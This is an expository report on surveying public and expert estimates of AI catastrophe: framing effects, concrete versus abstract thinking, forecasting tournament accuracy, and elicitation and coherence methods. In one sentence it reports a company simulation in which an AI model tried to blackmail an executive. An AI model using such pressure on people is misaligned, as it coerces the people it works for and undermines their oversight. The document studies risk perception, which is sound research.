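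About 180 people attended the event, and 89 of them answered the survey both before and after it. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change. People chose from ranges, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* uses the midpoints, so the median rose 20 points when the middle person moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The average rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times.

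People who had heard little about the subject changed their answers most.

| Heard or read about the risk before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The last row means very little, since only two people lowered their estimates. The four groups started with similar estimates, so having more room to rise does not explain why the newcomers moved most. The pattern also fits the experiment on science funding, in which people who knew less about the topic changed more. However, the survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event, so some people may have ticked "a little" because they had just realised how much there was to know.

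The audience had chosen to attend, so it was not typical of the public. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 people who answered both surveys already agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement. The 89 may not represent the audience either, because another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unconvinced.

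The lack of a control group is the more serious problem. Everyone who answered had heard the same talk, so we can't tell how much the estimates would have changed without it. People may have raised their answers because the arguments persuaded them, because the rest of the room seemed worried, or because they guessed what the organisers hoped to see. Anonymous answers reduce the last problem but don't remove it, and Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the paper. It would have been better to ask half of the audience before the talk and the other half only after it, or to send some people at random to a talk on a different subject.

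Even with a control group, the event would not have shown whether concrete material raises estimates. Soares presented a general argument, examples and answers to objections together, and any of these could have changed people's minds.

### Headlines and a "Doomsday" reading packet

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran experiments with a control group, which the Harvard event lacked. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they recruited 10,800 people for three studies in the United States and Britain. Each treatment group saw five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. The control group saw none.

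Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms and found no consistent evidence that it does. Reading about existential threats did make people rate AI as more capable of causing them, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third study, the rise was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

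The first study's question was awkward because it asked how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. A person might be sure that AI could cause a catastrophe and nearly sure that it won't. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first study and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. People rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones, but gave both about the same score for impact. It is odd that people scored a threat to humanity's existence about the same as biased software. Perhaps a ten-point scale leaves too little room at the top, or people give a high score to anything that sounds serious.

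Longer reading had a clearer effect on general attitudes. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions, and found little sign that it does. To check that reading could change opinions at all, they gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of seven or eight pages, with extracts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and a company's account of a simulation in which its model tried to blackmail an executive.

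Doomsday readers' average rating of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85 on a five-point scale, where higher meant more positive. Their faith in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85. Both ratings rose slightly among the other 718 participants, who read neutral articles about AI. Because Hou and colleagues assigned the packets at random, this difference is good evidence that the content of the Doomsday packet caused the falls. Doomsday readers' views on whether AI would replace doctors, teachers and other workers did not change.

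The result on loss of control is harder to interpret. The Doomsday readers agreed slightly less with statements about humans losing control of AI after reading than before, which Hou and colleagues treated as inconclusive. But the statements were different the second time, and agreement fell more in the four neutral groups, by 0.29 to 0.75 points compared with 0.14 among the Doomsday readers. The second set of statements was probably harder to agree with, so the packet may have made people more worried than they would otherwise have been. Hou and colleagues tested only the change within the Doomsday group, which can't show whether it did.

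Nobody in this experiment estimated the probability of a catastrophe. The packet also mixed general warnings with a specific story about blackmail, so either may have caused the fall.

### Messages that make people want to act

Campaigners care most about support for action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigns about extinction don't mobilise people and that campaigns about everyday harms could. Two staff of the Seismic Foundation wrote it with two colleagues from other organisations. The foundation is an advocacy group that wants the public to press governments for stronger rules on AI.

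An October 2025 study tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the ones in each set that made them most and least want to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall, though they came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

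Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that concrete messages work better than abstract ones. But the messages about jobs and extinction differed in subject as well as in concreteness, and they found that subject mattered more than style. One of the most concrete messages, in which someone described AI as "a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did badly and pulled down the average for messages about mental health.

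The method also forces people to choose, so the scores measure which messages they preferred, not how many people a message would persuade. The group's focus groups give a reason for caution about the winning theme. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Similarly, the writers who concentrated on their own medical appointment forgot about science funding.

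A campaign can combine the two kinds of message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservatives and liberals both responded well to a message that began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to recent incidents, and ended with catastrophe. These were small groups responding to arguments for safety rules, so their reactions show what people find persuasive rather than what they think will happen.

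### Likelier, nearer or more concrete?

A simpler explanation for these results is that people worry more about losing jobs to AI than about extinction because job losses are more likely or will come sooner. That would be a sensible reason to worry more, and this explanation doesn't depend on how people respond to descriptions.

Hoes and Gilardi's ratings fit this explanation well. People who rate two dangers as equally serious should worry less about the one they think is less likely. The university's press release, which SciTechDaily republished as *Today's AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025), instead contrasts "abstract future scenarios" with "specific, tangible problems". The experiments did not test that contrast, because nobody saw the same danger described both ways.

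Researchers' wording can't be the whole explanation either. *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) asked students an open question about their biggest concerns, with no descriptions to make one seem more vivid than another. Students mentioned job loss 44 times and extinction 9 times.

There is less evidence that a danger's nearness matters. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which Menon and Zhang told people that AI able to threaten their jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those given the earliest date were not significantly more alarmed than those given the latest. However, ScienceBlog reports that people barely changed their own expectations of when AI would automate jobs. If they didn't believe the date, the experiment can't show how they would react to a danger they thought was near.

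Some evidence suggests that concrete descriptions can even reduce worry. In *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026), technology students rated their concern at 3.70 on average for AI risks named directly and 3.10 for risks placed in everyday scenarios. For privacy, concern fell from 3.98 to 3.14 when the setting was a smart home. These ratings may be consistent, because a threat to privacy everywhere is a bigger problem than a threat in one house. Students may also have weighed the convenience of a smart home against the risk.

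People may think job loss is likelier partly because they can easily picture it, as experiments on availability would predict, so likelihood and concreteness are hard to separate as explanations for their worry. Hoes and Gilardi would get the same ratings whether or not concreteness had first raised the perceived likelihood. Asking people for more ratings can't solve this. A researcher has to change how concretely the danger is described while keeping the danger itself the same.

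None of the experiments above did this for both jobs and extinction. A suitable one would randomly assign people to read about either job loss or extinction, in either one plain sentence or a detailed story, and then measure probability, closeness, worry and support separately. The measurements could follow *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), a randomised study of climate communication that measured how likely people thought each future was, how distant climate change felt, how realistic the story seemed and what emotions they felt.

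If concrete detail itself raises worry, a detailed story should worry people more even when their probability estimates stay the same, and a detailed story about extinction should close much of the gap in worry between extinction and job loss. If the gap exists because people think job loss is more likely, worry should rise only when the estimate does, and job loss should still worry people more when both dangers are described in equal detail. Researchers could also compare dangers that people already consider equally likely, choosing pairs from the 18 AI scenarios that voters rated separately for likelihood and impact in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024).

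The experiment would need about 1,200 people to detect an overall effect of detail as small as the 0.16 for science funding. To detect whether detail matters more for extinction than for jobs, it would need about 4,900 people if that difference were also 0.16. This is roughly as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their third study.

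## Which kind of question has proved more accurate

Most of the experiments so far changed people's estimates without showing whether the new estimates were more accurate. Testing accuracy requires questions with known answers. The closest test of abstract against concrete thinking used ordinary causes of death, not AI.

### Yearly risks of death in Germany

Lermer, Streicher and colleagues (2016), in *Thinking Concretely Increases the Perceived Likelihood of Risks*, asked 93 students and graduates of a Bavarian university how likely a person in Germany was to die within a year from each of 11 causes, and from any cause. Participants chose from a list of odds running from 1 in 1 to 1 in 100 million. Before giving their estimates, 33 of them named a broader category for each of 30 items, such as "plant" for "flower", to make them think abstractly. Another 30 named a narrower one, such as "rose",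 to make them think concretely. The other 30 did neither task.

The correct answers came from official statistics for 2011. Concussion killed 47 people that year, or 1 in 1.7 million, and cancer killed 1 in 359. The table shows how far each group's estimates were from the statistics on the four rarest risks (1 in 70,000 or rarer) and the four most common (about 1 in 4,000 or more). The table also includes a later study with 85 risk managers at a reinsurance company. The multiples come from averages of the logarithms.

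| Group | People | Rarest risks | Most common risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, broader categories | 33 | 8 times too high | 23 times too low |
| Students, no exercise | 30 | 13 times too high | 27 times too low |
| Students, narrower categories | 30 | 47 times too high | 5 times too low |
| Risk managers, broader categories | 25 | 9 times too high | 9 times too low |
| Risk managers, no exercise | 26 | 1.3 times too high | 29 times too low |
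| Risk managers, narrower categories | 34 | 10 times too high | 7 times too low |

Among the students, abstract thinkers were more accurate about the rarest risks and concrete thinkers about the common ones. The evidence is modest. The difference between the three groups was statistically significant for common risks (p = 0.036) but just missed the usual threshold of 0.05 for the rarest ones (p = 0.066). Lermer and colleagues then compared the groups in pairs, using a test that does not correct for multiple comparisons. The abstract thinkers gave almost the same answers as the students who did no exercise, so the effect came almost entirely from concrete thinkers giving higher estimates.

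The errors on common risks are smaller than they look because Lermer and colleagues compared each estimate with a round figure from the list of odds. Cancer's 1 in 359, for example, counted as 1 in 100. Using the exact statistics would cut the multiples in the last column by slightly more than half but leave the groups in the same order.

A second study asked 115 students and graduates about their own risk of dying. The averages differed in the same direction, but the overall difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.109), and there was no sign of an effect on common risks (p = 0.555). This study could not test accuracy, because official figures for all Germans are not the right answer for one 30-year-old.

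For the risk managers, however, both exercises raised estimates by about the same amount, and the managers who did neither were almost exactly right about the rarest risks. Many managers said afterwards that the exercise had puzzled them. Lermer and colleagues suggest that this made them think harder and more concretely, whichever version they did. Another possibility is that naming categories doesn't reliably produce an abstract frame of mind, which would fit the many failed replications of other construal experiments.

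Neither exercise made people much better at telling rare risks from common ones. The common risks were about 500 times as likely as the rarest, but the students' estimates for the two sets differed by a factor of only three to six. Concrete thinking raised all the estimates, which improved those that had been too low and worsened those that had been too high.

The list also included the chance of dying of any cause, which is close to a bare question. The abstract thinkers in the first study put this at about 1 in 12,000, when the true figure was 1 in 96. They put the chance of dying of a heart attack higher, at about 1 in 2,300, which breaks the "or" rule because deaths from any cause include deaths from heart attacks. The concrete thinkers got the order right, with 1 in 470 for any death and 1 in 740 for a heart attack. But in the second study, all three groups gave a higher chance of dying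 of cancer than of dying of any cause at all.

### Choosing a frame of mind for AI catastrophe

Lermer and colleagues suggest using abstract thinking to estimate extremely unlikely events and concrete thinking for common ones. They accept that a person would need a rough idea of the probability to choose between them. That makes the advice circular for AI catastrophe, since the probability is what people are trying to find out.

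The experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 3% chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100, or about 1 in 2,600 a year. That falls between heart attacks and pneumonia on the German list, so the experts should think concretely, which would probably raise their estimate. The graduates who answered in odds gave 1 in 30 million, or about 1 in 2 billion a year, so they should think abstractly, which would keep their estimate low. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year, close to the risk of dying in German traffic. Lermer and colleagues did not report which frame of mind was more accurate for risks in that middle range. Following the same advice would tend to confirm what each group already believed.

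### The tournament's first results

Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment on AI questions. The remaining evidence comes from forecasts about AI whose outcomes are now known.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and that both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose average score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

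Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. The table gives the probabilities they had put on what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best AI score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best AI score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

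An earlier test had a similar result. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023, and superforecasters underestimated progress the most. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

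The superforecasters' caution served them better on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters were also closer on how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, though both groups' forecasts were at least 30 times too high. Caution is a good habit in fields that change slowly. Two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as the typical individual forecaster in the tournament.

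The four AI results are also weaker evidence than four independent misses would be. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But faster-than-expected progress in language models probably explains most of them. If the four always happened together, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, or 1 in 43.

The institute also checked whether more accurate forecasters had different views about long-run risks. The correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant. But participants differed little in accuracy, only 38 questions had resolved, and many of those were about unlikely events that didn't happen, which nearly everyone forecasts well. The result is therefore only weak evidence that short-run skill is unrelated to judging extinction risk.

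Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares the best and worst fifths of predictors. Among superforecasters, the best fifth put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4% and the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The best predictors may understand the arguments better. Another possible explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do, so someone whose estimate is far from the group's will predict the group badly. Since the typical estimate was only a few per cent, almost everyone far from it was far above it.

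### A mathematical problem 24 years early

The most striking miss comes from the AI Impacts survey, which asked AI researchers in October 2023 when a machine could take a list of long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics and solve one without further human help. The question gave as examples the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems worth $1 million each, six of which were still unsolved. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 50% chance within 27 years, by 2050. The researchers expected all 38 of the survey's other tasks to take less time, including wiring a new house (17 years).

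Less than three years later, on 1 September 2026, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six open Millennium Prize problems, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). As many as 10,000 copies worked at once for about 88 hours and solved one of the problems, proving that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents the proof, along with a version that a computer can check line by line.

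The result closely fits the survey's wording, although two mathematicians who had used OpenAI's tools on related problems asked whether their drafts had helped to train the model. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work, but that it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use had improved its models. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November fits less clearly, because the survey asked for a solution without more human input. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes the mathematician Levent Alpöge guiding Anthropic's Claude towards the proof.

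Even after the first solution, forecasters did not expect a second so soon. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

Researchers usually gave earlier forecasts when the survey asked for dates than when it asked for probabilities, so asking for dates probably produced forecasts closer to 2026. Grace and colleagues published only a combined figure for this task. If the two formats differed by a factor of two, as they did for "every task", the two forecasts would have been roughly 19 and 38 years away, and both would have been very wrong.

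Even if asking for dates proved more accurate here, that would not show it is the better method. A format that makes every forecast earlier will seem accurate whenever something happens early, just as concrete thinking seemed accurate on common causes of death. If nobody builds a robot that can wire a house until 2050, asking for probabilities will probably be more accurate on that question.

A fairer test would use all the milestones with a clear outcome, including those that AI has not reached. Anyone with the data could use the curve that the survey team fitted to each researcher's answers to find the probability of a milestone by a certain date, score that probability against what happened, and compare the two formats. The anonymised answers from 2023 are public, but nobody appears to have published this comparison. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016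 survey, expected the nearer milestones to show how reliable individual experts were. Someone would also have to judge whether AI has reached the more disputable milestones, such as a system that routinely thinks of and proves theorems good enough for top journals.

### Forecasts for 2025

Shorter-term forecasts with precise numbers have done better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed 421 people's forecasts from an AI Digest survey about what would happen by the end of 2025. Most of the forecasters were early in their careers, and three quarters gave human-level AI more than a 10% chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

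| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
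| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were nearly right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more, but much less accurate about revenue and public opinion. Epoch AI suggests that the forecasters had better data to extrapolate for benchmarks than for AI's effects on the world.

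The revenue question contributed to the error by giving respondents a precise but outdated baseline. Its $4.7 billion figure relied on an August 2024 number for OpenAI, but the three companies actually started from about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would give about $22 billion from the correct baseline, closer to the actual result but still far too low.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average squared error of these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%, but three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because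 OpenAI dropped the category.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 made forecasts that were about as accurate as those of people who expected it later, so a year of results gave little evidence of which group was right about the next ten years.

### From milestones to extinction

A single early milestone is weaker evidence than it seems, even about the speed of AI. Suppose one person gave an AI a 50% chance of solving a famous problem within 27 years, and another gave it a 50% chance within 10 years. If both assumed the chance was the same every year, the first would have put the chance of a solution by September 2026 at about 7%, and the second at about 18%. If an AI did solve it by then, an observer who had found the two equally credible should give the second about a 72% chance of being right.

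The effect on estimates of catastrophe is smaller still. The experts on the LEAP panel put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid. Someone who thought slow and rapid progress were equally likely, and the only possibilities, would estimate 6%. Raising the probability of rapid progress to 72% would increase that estimate to just under 8%. In Carlsmith's chain of six steps, setting the probability that capable AI arrives in time to 100% raises the total from 5% to 8%.

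Such a change may be right, but a mathematical proof doesn't test the more important judgments: whether the 10% is calibrated, whether people would deploy dangerous systems, and whether anyone could contain the damage. Experts predicted benchmark scores better than superforecasters did, which is a reason to trust them more about how soon powerful AI will arrive, but a much weaker reason to prefer their 3% for extinction to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

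### Do superforecasters avoid contradictions?

Researchers can test whether judgments are coherent even when nobody can check their accuracy. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) gave reasoning problems to undergraduates and to superforecasters and less successful forecasters from tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. The second of their two surveys, with 67 superforecasters, 90 other forecasters and 186 undergraduates, included five problems about updating a probability on new evidence.

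One of them concerns breast cancer screening. Of women aged 40 who attend, 1% have cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and for 9.6% of women without it. Among 1,000 women who attend, ten have cancer and eight of those ten test positive. About 95 of the 990 women without cancer also test positive, so the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is 8 in 103, or about 8%.

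40% of the superforecasters came within a percentage point of the right answer, compared with 18% of the other forecasters and 11% of the undergraduates. The superforecasters did best on all five problems, but on three of them fewer than half were right. Those who got a problem wrong were generally as far off as everyone else who did.

In a separate task, participants read forecasts containing phrases such as "almost impossible" and gave the lowest and highest probabilities that each phrase could plausibly mean. Superforecasters gave the narrowest ranges, but their range for "almost impossible" was 15 to 17 percentage points wide. Every median estimate of AI extinction in the tournament would fit within that range.

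Mellers and colleagues also describe earlier studies that tested people's coherence and gave more weight to the forecasts of those who did well. This sometimes made the combined forecast more than 30% more accurate than a simple average. That is encouraging for subjects where nobody can score forecasts, though the studies used questions whose answers could be checked.

The study's problems did not test for the contradictions that matter most here, because nobody compared a detailed story with a general event or gave separate probabilities to a list of pathways. Skill at updating may not protect people from those errors. In Tetlock's scenario exercises, the experts whose total probabilities exceeded 100% by the most were foxes, the kind of thinkers who usually forecast best.

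## How to ask about AI catastrophe

Even superforecasters contradict themselves, so choosing good forecasters won't make up for a badly designed survey. Nobody can check estimates of AI catastrophe, but a researcher can measure how much the answers depend on the wording, fix some contradictions, and include a few questions that will have answers within years. These steps take respondents' time and patience.

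### Define the event, then vary the wording

The researcher should first specify the threshold for catastrophe and the date, or respondents will answer about different events. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 3% chance of extinction and a 12% chance that a tenth of humanity would die, so asking them about "AI catastrophe" without defining it could have produced either estimate.

A clear definition takes some testing. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, recommend having at least two specialists, ideally from outside the panel, read the draft questions. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), only seven experts gave estimates for every task, and the researchers had to discard data from two experts who had misread the question. A precise definition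 leaves out some harms that people worry about, and a very long one can confuse people, as the three and a half pages of instructions for the LEAP panel did.

It also helps to ask for the probability of one event. *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, a guide for economists who run experiments, advises against asking what percentage of people will do something. Someone who thinks 20%, 30% and 60% are all possible could report the most likely figure, the middle one or the average. Hemming and colleagues prefer to ask for frequencies wherever possible, but an event that can happen only once has no frequency.

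After defining the event, the researcher should randomly assign respondents to different wordings and publish the result for each. AI Impacts did this with "tasks" and "occupations" and found that the two wordings produced forecasts 69 years apart. Splitting the sample makes each estimate less precise. If 400 people are split evenly between four versions, the margin of error for each version is about twice that for the whole group.

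### Choose a scale that doesn't suggest an answer

In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020) randomly varied four features of a survey. They asked 106 researchers and practitioners to predict the results of three large experiments in Africa, such as the effect of home visits on HIV testing in Mozambique. The table gives the average predicted effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much people normally differ.

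| Feature | Versions | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the effect in an example | 0.1 or 0.3 | 0.16 or 0.17 |
| Units | original units or standard deviations | 0.16 or 0.17 |
| Way of answering | typing or a slider | 0.16 or 0.17 |
| Ends of the slider | ±0.5 or ±1.0 | 0.12 or 0.21 |

Only the length of the slider mattered, with the longer slider raising the average by three quarters. The shorter slider had not cut off high answers, because only one person using it chose the maximum. People seem to have taken the ends of the scale as a hint about what was reasonable, or used them as a starting point.

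This is a good reason to let people type a number, as the toolbox also suggests. It is weaker evidence that examples are harmless, because the two examples differed only by a factor of three, while the Forecasting Research Institute showed graduates a list that ran from 1 in 2 to 1 in 10 million. Reference events should therefore cover the whole range fairly evenly and not cluster where the researcher expects the answers to fall. Coin tosses can fill the gaps, since the chance of ten heads in a row is about 1 in 1,000 and of 20 about 1 in a million. Any list may still steer people, so some respondents should answer without one.

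In their 2022 proposal for forecasting tournaments on existential risk, Karger and colleagues suggested asking forecasters for death tolls instead of probabilities. Forecasters would estimate the number of deaths from a given cause that has a 25%, 1% or 0.1% chance of being exceeded. They would no longer choose from a researcher's list of answers, but the researcher would still choose the probabilities, and forecasters would still have to understand what 0.1% means. This format may also have a bias of its own, since AI researchers' answers implied earlier dates when the survey fixed the probabilities and asked for years than when it fixed the years and asked for probabilities.

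### Ask the bare question before the scenario

A respondent can't forget a scenario after reading it, so the question without a scenario should come first. The Harvard audience, for example, gave higher estimates after the talk about extinction than before it. Order can matter even when there is no scenario. Experts in the benchmark study worked through tasks from easiest to hardest, and some said they had felt inclined to raise their probability with each task.

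Hemming and colleagues also hold back background information until everyone has given a first estimate, because experts can anchor on numbers in the briefing, even irrelevant ones. But people who have already written 5% may stick to it after reading the scenario to seem consistent. The researcher can measure this effect by giving a random quarter of respondents the scenario before the bare question.

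A list of pathways to catastrophe should come later too, along with an equally detailed list of ways to avoid it. Doctors gave diagnoses higher probabilities when the question listed them, so a survey that lists only the dangers will probably inflate their estimated probabilities. Nobody appears to have tested a balanced list on questions about AI, and adding the second list doubles the amount respondents have to read.

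Asking about each item separately, with unrelated questions in between, lets the researcher check whether a person's estimates are coherent. Having people divide 100% among the items would be simpler, but their answers would always add up, so the researcher would learn nothing from the total.

### Ask again

Carlsmith's estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Asking someone twice can show how much their answer varies in this way, and the average of the two answers should be less noisy than either.

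In Hemming and colleagues' IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), experts give their estimates twice. Each expert first privately gives the lowest plausible probability, then the highest, then a best guess, in that order so that the best guess doesn't limit how widely they think. They then see everyone's answers under code names and discuss them with a facilitator, who tries to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, not to get the group to agree. Afterwards each expert answers again in private, and the organisers average the results.

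In one exercise, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one gave 0.5 or less, but the remaining answer was so high that the average was 10.16. After a discussion, three experts changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) also found that discussion improved accuracy and that group averages were almost always more accurate than individual estimates.

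Discussion will probably help less with questions about AI. An expert can learn that a starfish estimate was far too high, but four months of argument in the 2022 tournament barely changed either side's estimates of extinction risk. Discussion could still reveal that someone has misread the question. The researcher should also ask some respondents again without any discussion, to separate the effect of discussion from ordinary variation in people's answers. IDEA takes two to six weeks for one group, after two weeks to four months of preparation.

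### Include questions with early answers

A survey should also include short-run questions, and conditional ones that link them to the forecast for 2100.

Karger and colleagues proposed the evidence ratio, a measure of how informative a short-run event would be. Suppose forecasters' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 13% if an AI system passes a certain test by 2030 and 3% if none does, and individual estimates typically differ from these averages by about five percentage points. The ratio is (13 − 3) / 5, or 2. An unrelated event, such as the Boston Red Sox winning the World Series, would have a ratio of about zero because it wouldn't change anyone's estimate. A high ratio shows only that forecasters agree the event matters, and they could all be wrong.

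The choice of scoring rule matters for rare events. Suppose an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.01%. Squared error gives them nearly equal penalties of 0.98 and 1.00, while a logarithmic rule gives 4.6 and 9.2. Karger and colleagues prefer the logarithmic rule for this reason, although it may also encourage people to raise their lowest estimates to avoid a large penalty.

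They also planned to have forecasters practise on simulated worlds in which the right answer is below 1%, and to use conditional trees so that forecasters would rarely have to judge a tiny probability directly. Neither plan has results yet.

### When the parts do not add up

Suppose a respondent estimates a 4% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The same person later gives 3% for a catastrophe through loss of control, 2% through deliberate misuse, 2% through an accident and 1% through any other way. The instructions were to count each catastrophe once, under its main cause, so the four estimates should add up to 4%, but they add up to 8%.

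The best remedy is to show the respondent the contradiction and ask for new answers. If that isn't possible, the researcher can find the coherent set of numbers with the smallest sum of squared changes from the original answers. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues describe this least-squares method for whole panels in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*. Here a gap of four points is split equally among five answers, so each moves by 0.8 points. The overall figure rises to 4.8%, and the pathways fall to 2.2%, 1.2%, 1.2% and 0.2%, which add up to 4.8%.

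Whatever happens, the adjusted answers can't have a larger total squared error than the originals. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) credits this guarantee to a 2009 theorem by Predd and others. In the example, if there is no catastrophe, the total falls by 3.2 squared percentage points, from 34 to 30.8. If AI causes a catastrophe through loss of control, it falls by the same amount, from 18,634 to 18,630.8.

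However, the guarantee covers the five answers together, not the overall estimate alone, which is the answer most people will quote. If no catastrophe happens, the squared error of the overall estimate rises from 16 to about 23.

Equal shifts also change small answers the most in proportion to their size. "Any other way" loses four fifths of its probability, although it covers all the routes nobody has thought of. *Long-Horizon Forecasting of Complete Financial Statements with Forma* (2026) describes the same problem in company accounts. An equal dollar adjustment to every line was trivial for total assets but enormous for small items, and it ruined the forecasts. Adjusting the more uncertain figures by larger amounts made the accounts add up without a significant loss on the main measure of accuracy. The last column of the table adjusts the AI answers in this way, assuming that the uncertainty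 in each answer is proportional to its size.

| | Original answer | Equal shifts | Larger shifts for more uncertain answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI catastrophe | 4% | 4.8% | 5.88% |
| Loss of control | 3% | 2.2% | 1.94% |
| Misuse | 2% | 1.2% | 1.53% |
| Accident | 2% | 1.2% | 1.53% |
| Any other way | 1% | 0.2% | 0.88% |

Both columns are coherent, and nothing in the respondent's answers shows which is better. The researcher should publish the original answers as well.

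### When adjusted answers are more accurate

Adjusting estimates to make them coherent has improved their accuracy in several studies where researchers could check the answers. *Probability bootstrapping* (1997) reports that in two subject areas, people's adjusted estimates were closer than their original ones to how often the events happened.

Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, went further by giving more weight to people whose answers were more coherent. They reanalysed a study in which 58 students judged related statements on 60 topics, for example that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the Moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. The weighting cut the average error by up to 21% compared with treating everyone equally. It worked better when the related statements were far apart in the questionnaire. Someone who knows it was Armstrong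 will be consistent without trying, while someone who is guessing has to remember an answer from dozens of questions earlier to stay consistent.

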